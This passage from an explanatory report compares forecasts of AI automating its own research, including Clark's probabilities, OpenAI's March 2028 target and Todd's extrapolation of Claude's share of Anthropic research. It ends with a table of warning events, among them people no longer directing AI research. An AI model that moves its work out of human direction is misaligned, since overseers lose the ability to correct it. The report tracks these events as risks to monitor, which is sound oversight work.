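Published forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. Clark's forecast, reported by the news site The Decoder in May 2026, is the clearest because it gives probabilities for AI building its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, which a company may choose partly to motivate its staff. In The Indian Express, OpenAI describes the goal as a model that can further progress on deep learning and alignment, a definition that allows human involvement.

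According to 정, the joint paper's forecast concerns research projects that would take people months. Two other forecasts appeared after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. Salvaggio quotes the other, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to match the best human AI researchers very soon.

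| Forecast or target | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | AI can further progress on deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| GovAI's joint paper, September 2026 | AI does most research projects that take people months | Within two years |
| Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then nearly all of it is automated | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 |
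| Patel, November 2026 | AI is as good as the best people at AI research | Within "a couple of months" |

Extrapolations like Todd's depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude's share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 50% in January 2027 and 100% in late November. If instead the ratio of work Claude leads to work people lead kept doubling every month, as it roughly did over that period, Claude's share would be above 90% in January. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is the hardest to automate. And since people supervise the work that Claude leads, even a share of 100% would not fulfil Clark's forecast.

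Forecasters can also be too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His underestimate is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but not to assume that a trend only a few months old will continue.

Whatever the dates, researchers can check whether each event has happened:

| Warning event | What would show it | Reported by December 2026? |
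|---|---|---|
| A better scaffold makes an existing model dangerous | The same model passes a danger level only with the new scaffold | Not clearly. New scaffolds have raised coding scores and agents have broken into real systems, but the evidence doesn't connect the two |
| People stop directing AI research | AI chooses the problems and judges the results, and people no longer change its decisions | No. AI leads a growing share of the work at Anthropic, but people still supervise it |
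| Progress sustains its own acceleration | The pace keeps rising without faster growth in staff or computing power | Not established. METR found one doubling and a significant risk of more |
| AI can judge its own open-ended research | Agents abandon failing approaches, and experts accept their results | No. In the small test by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected both results |
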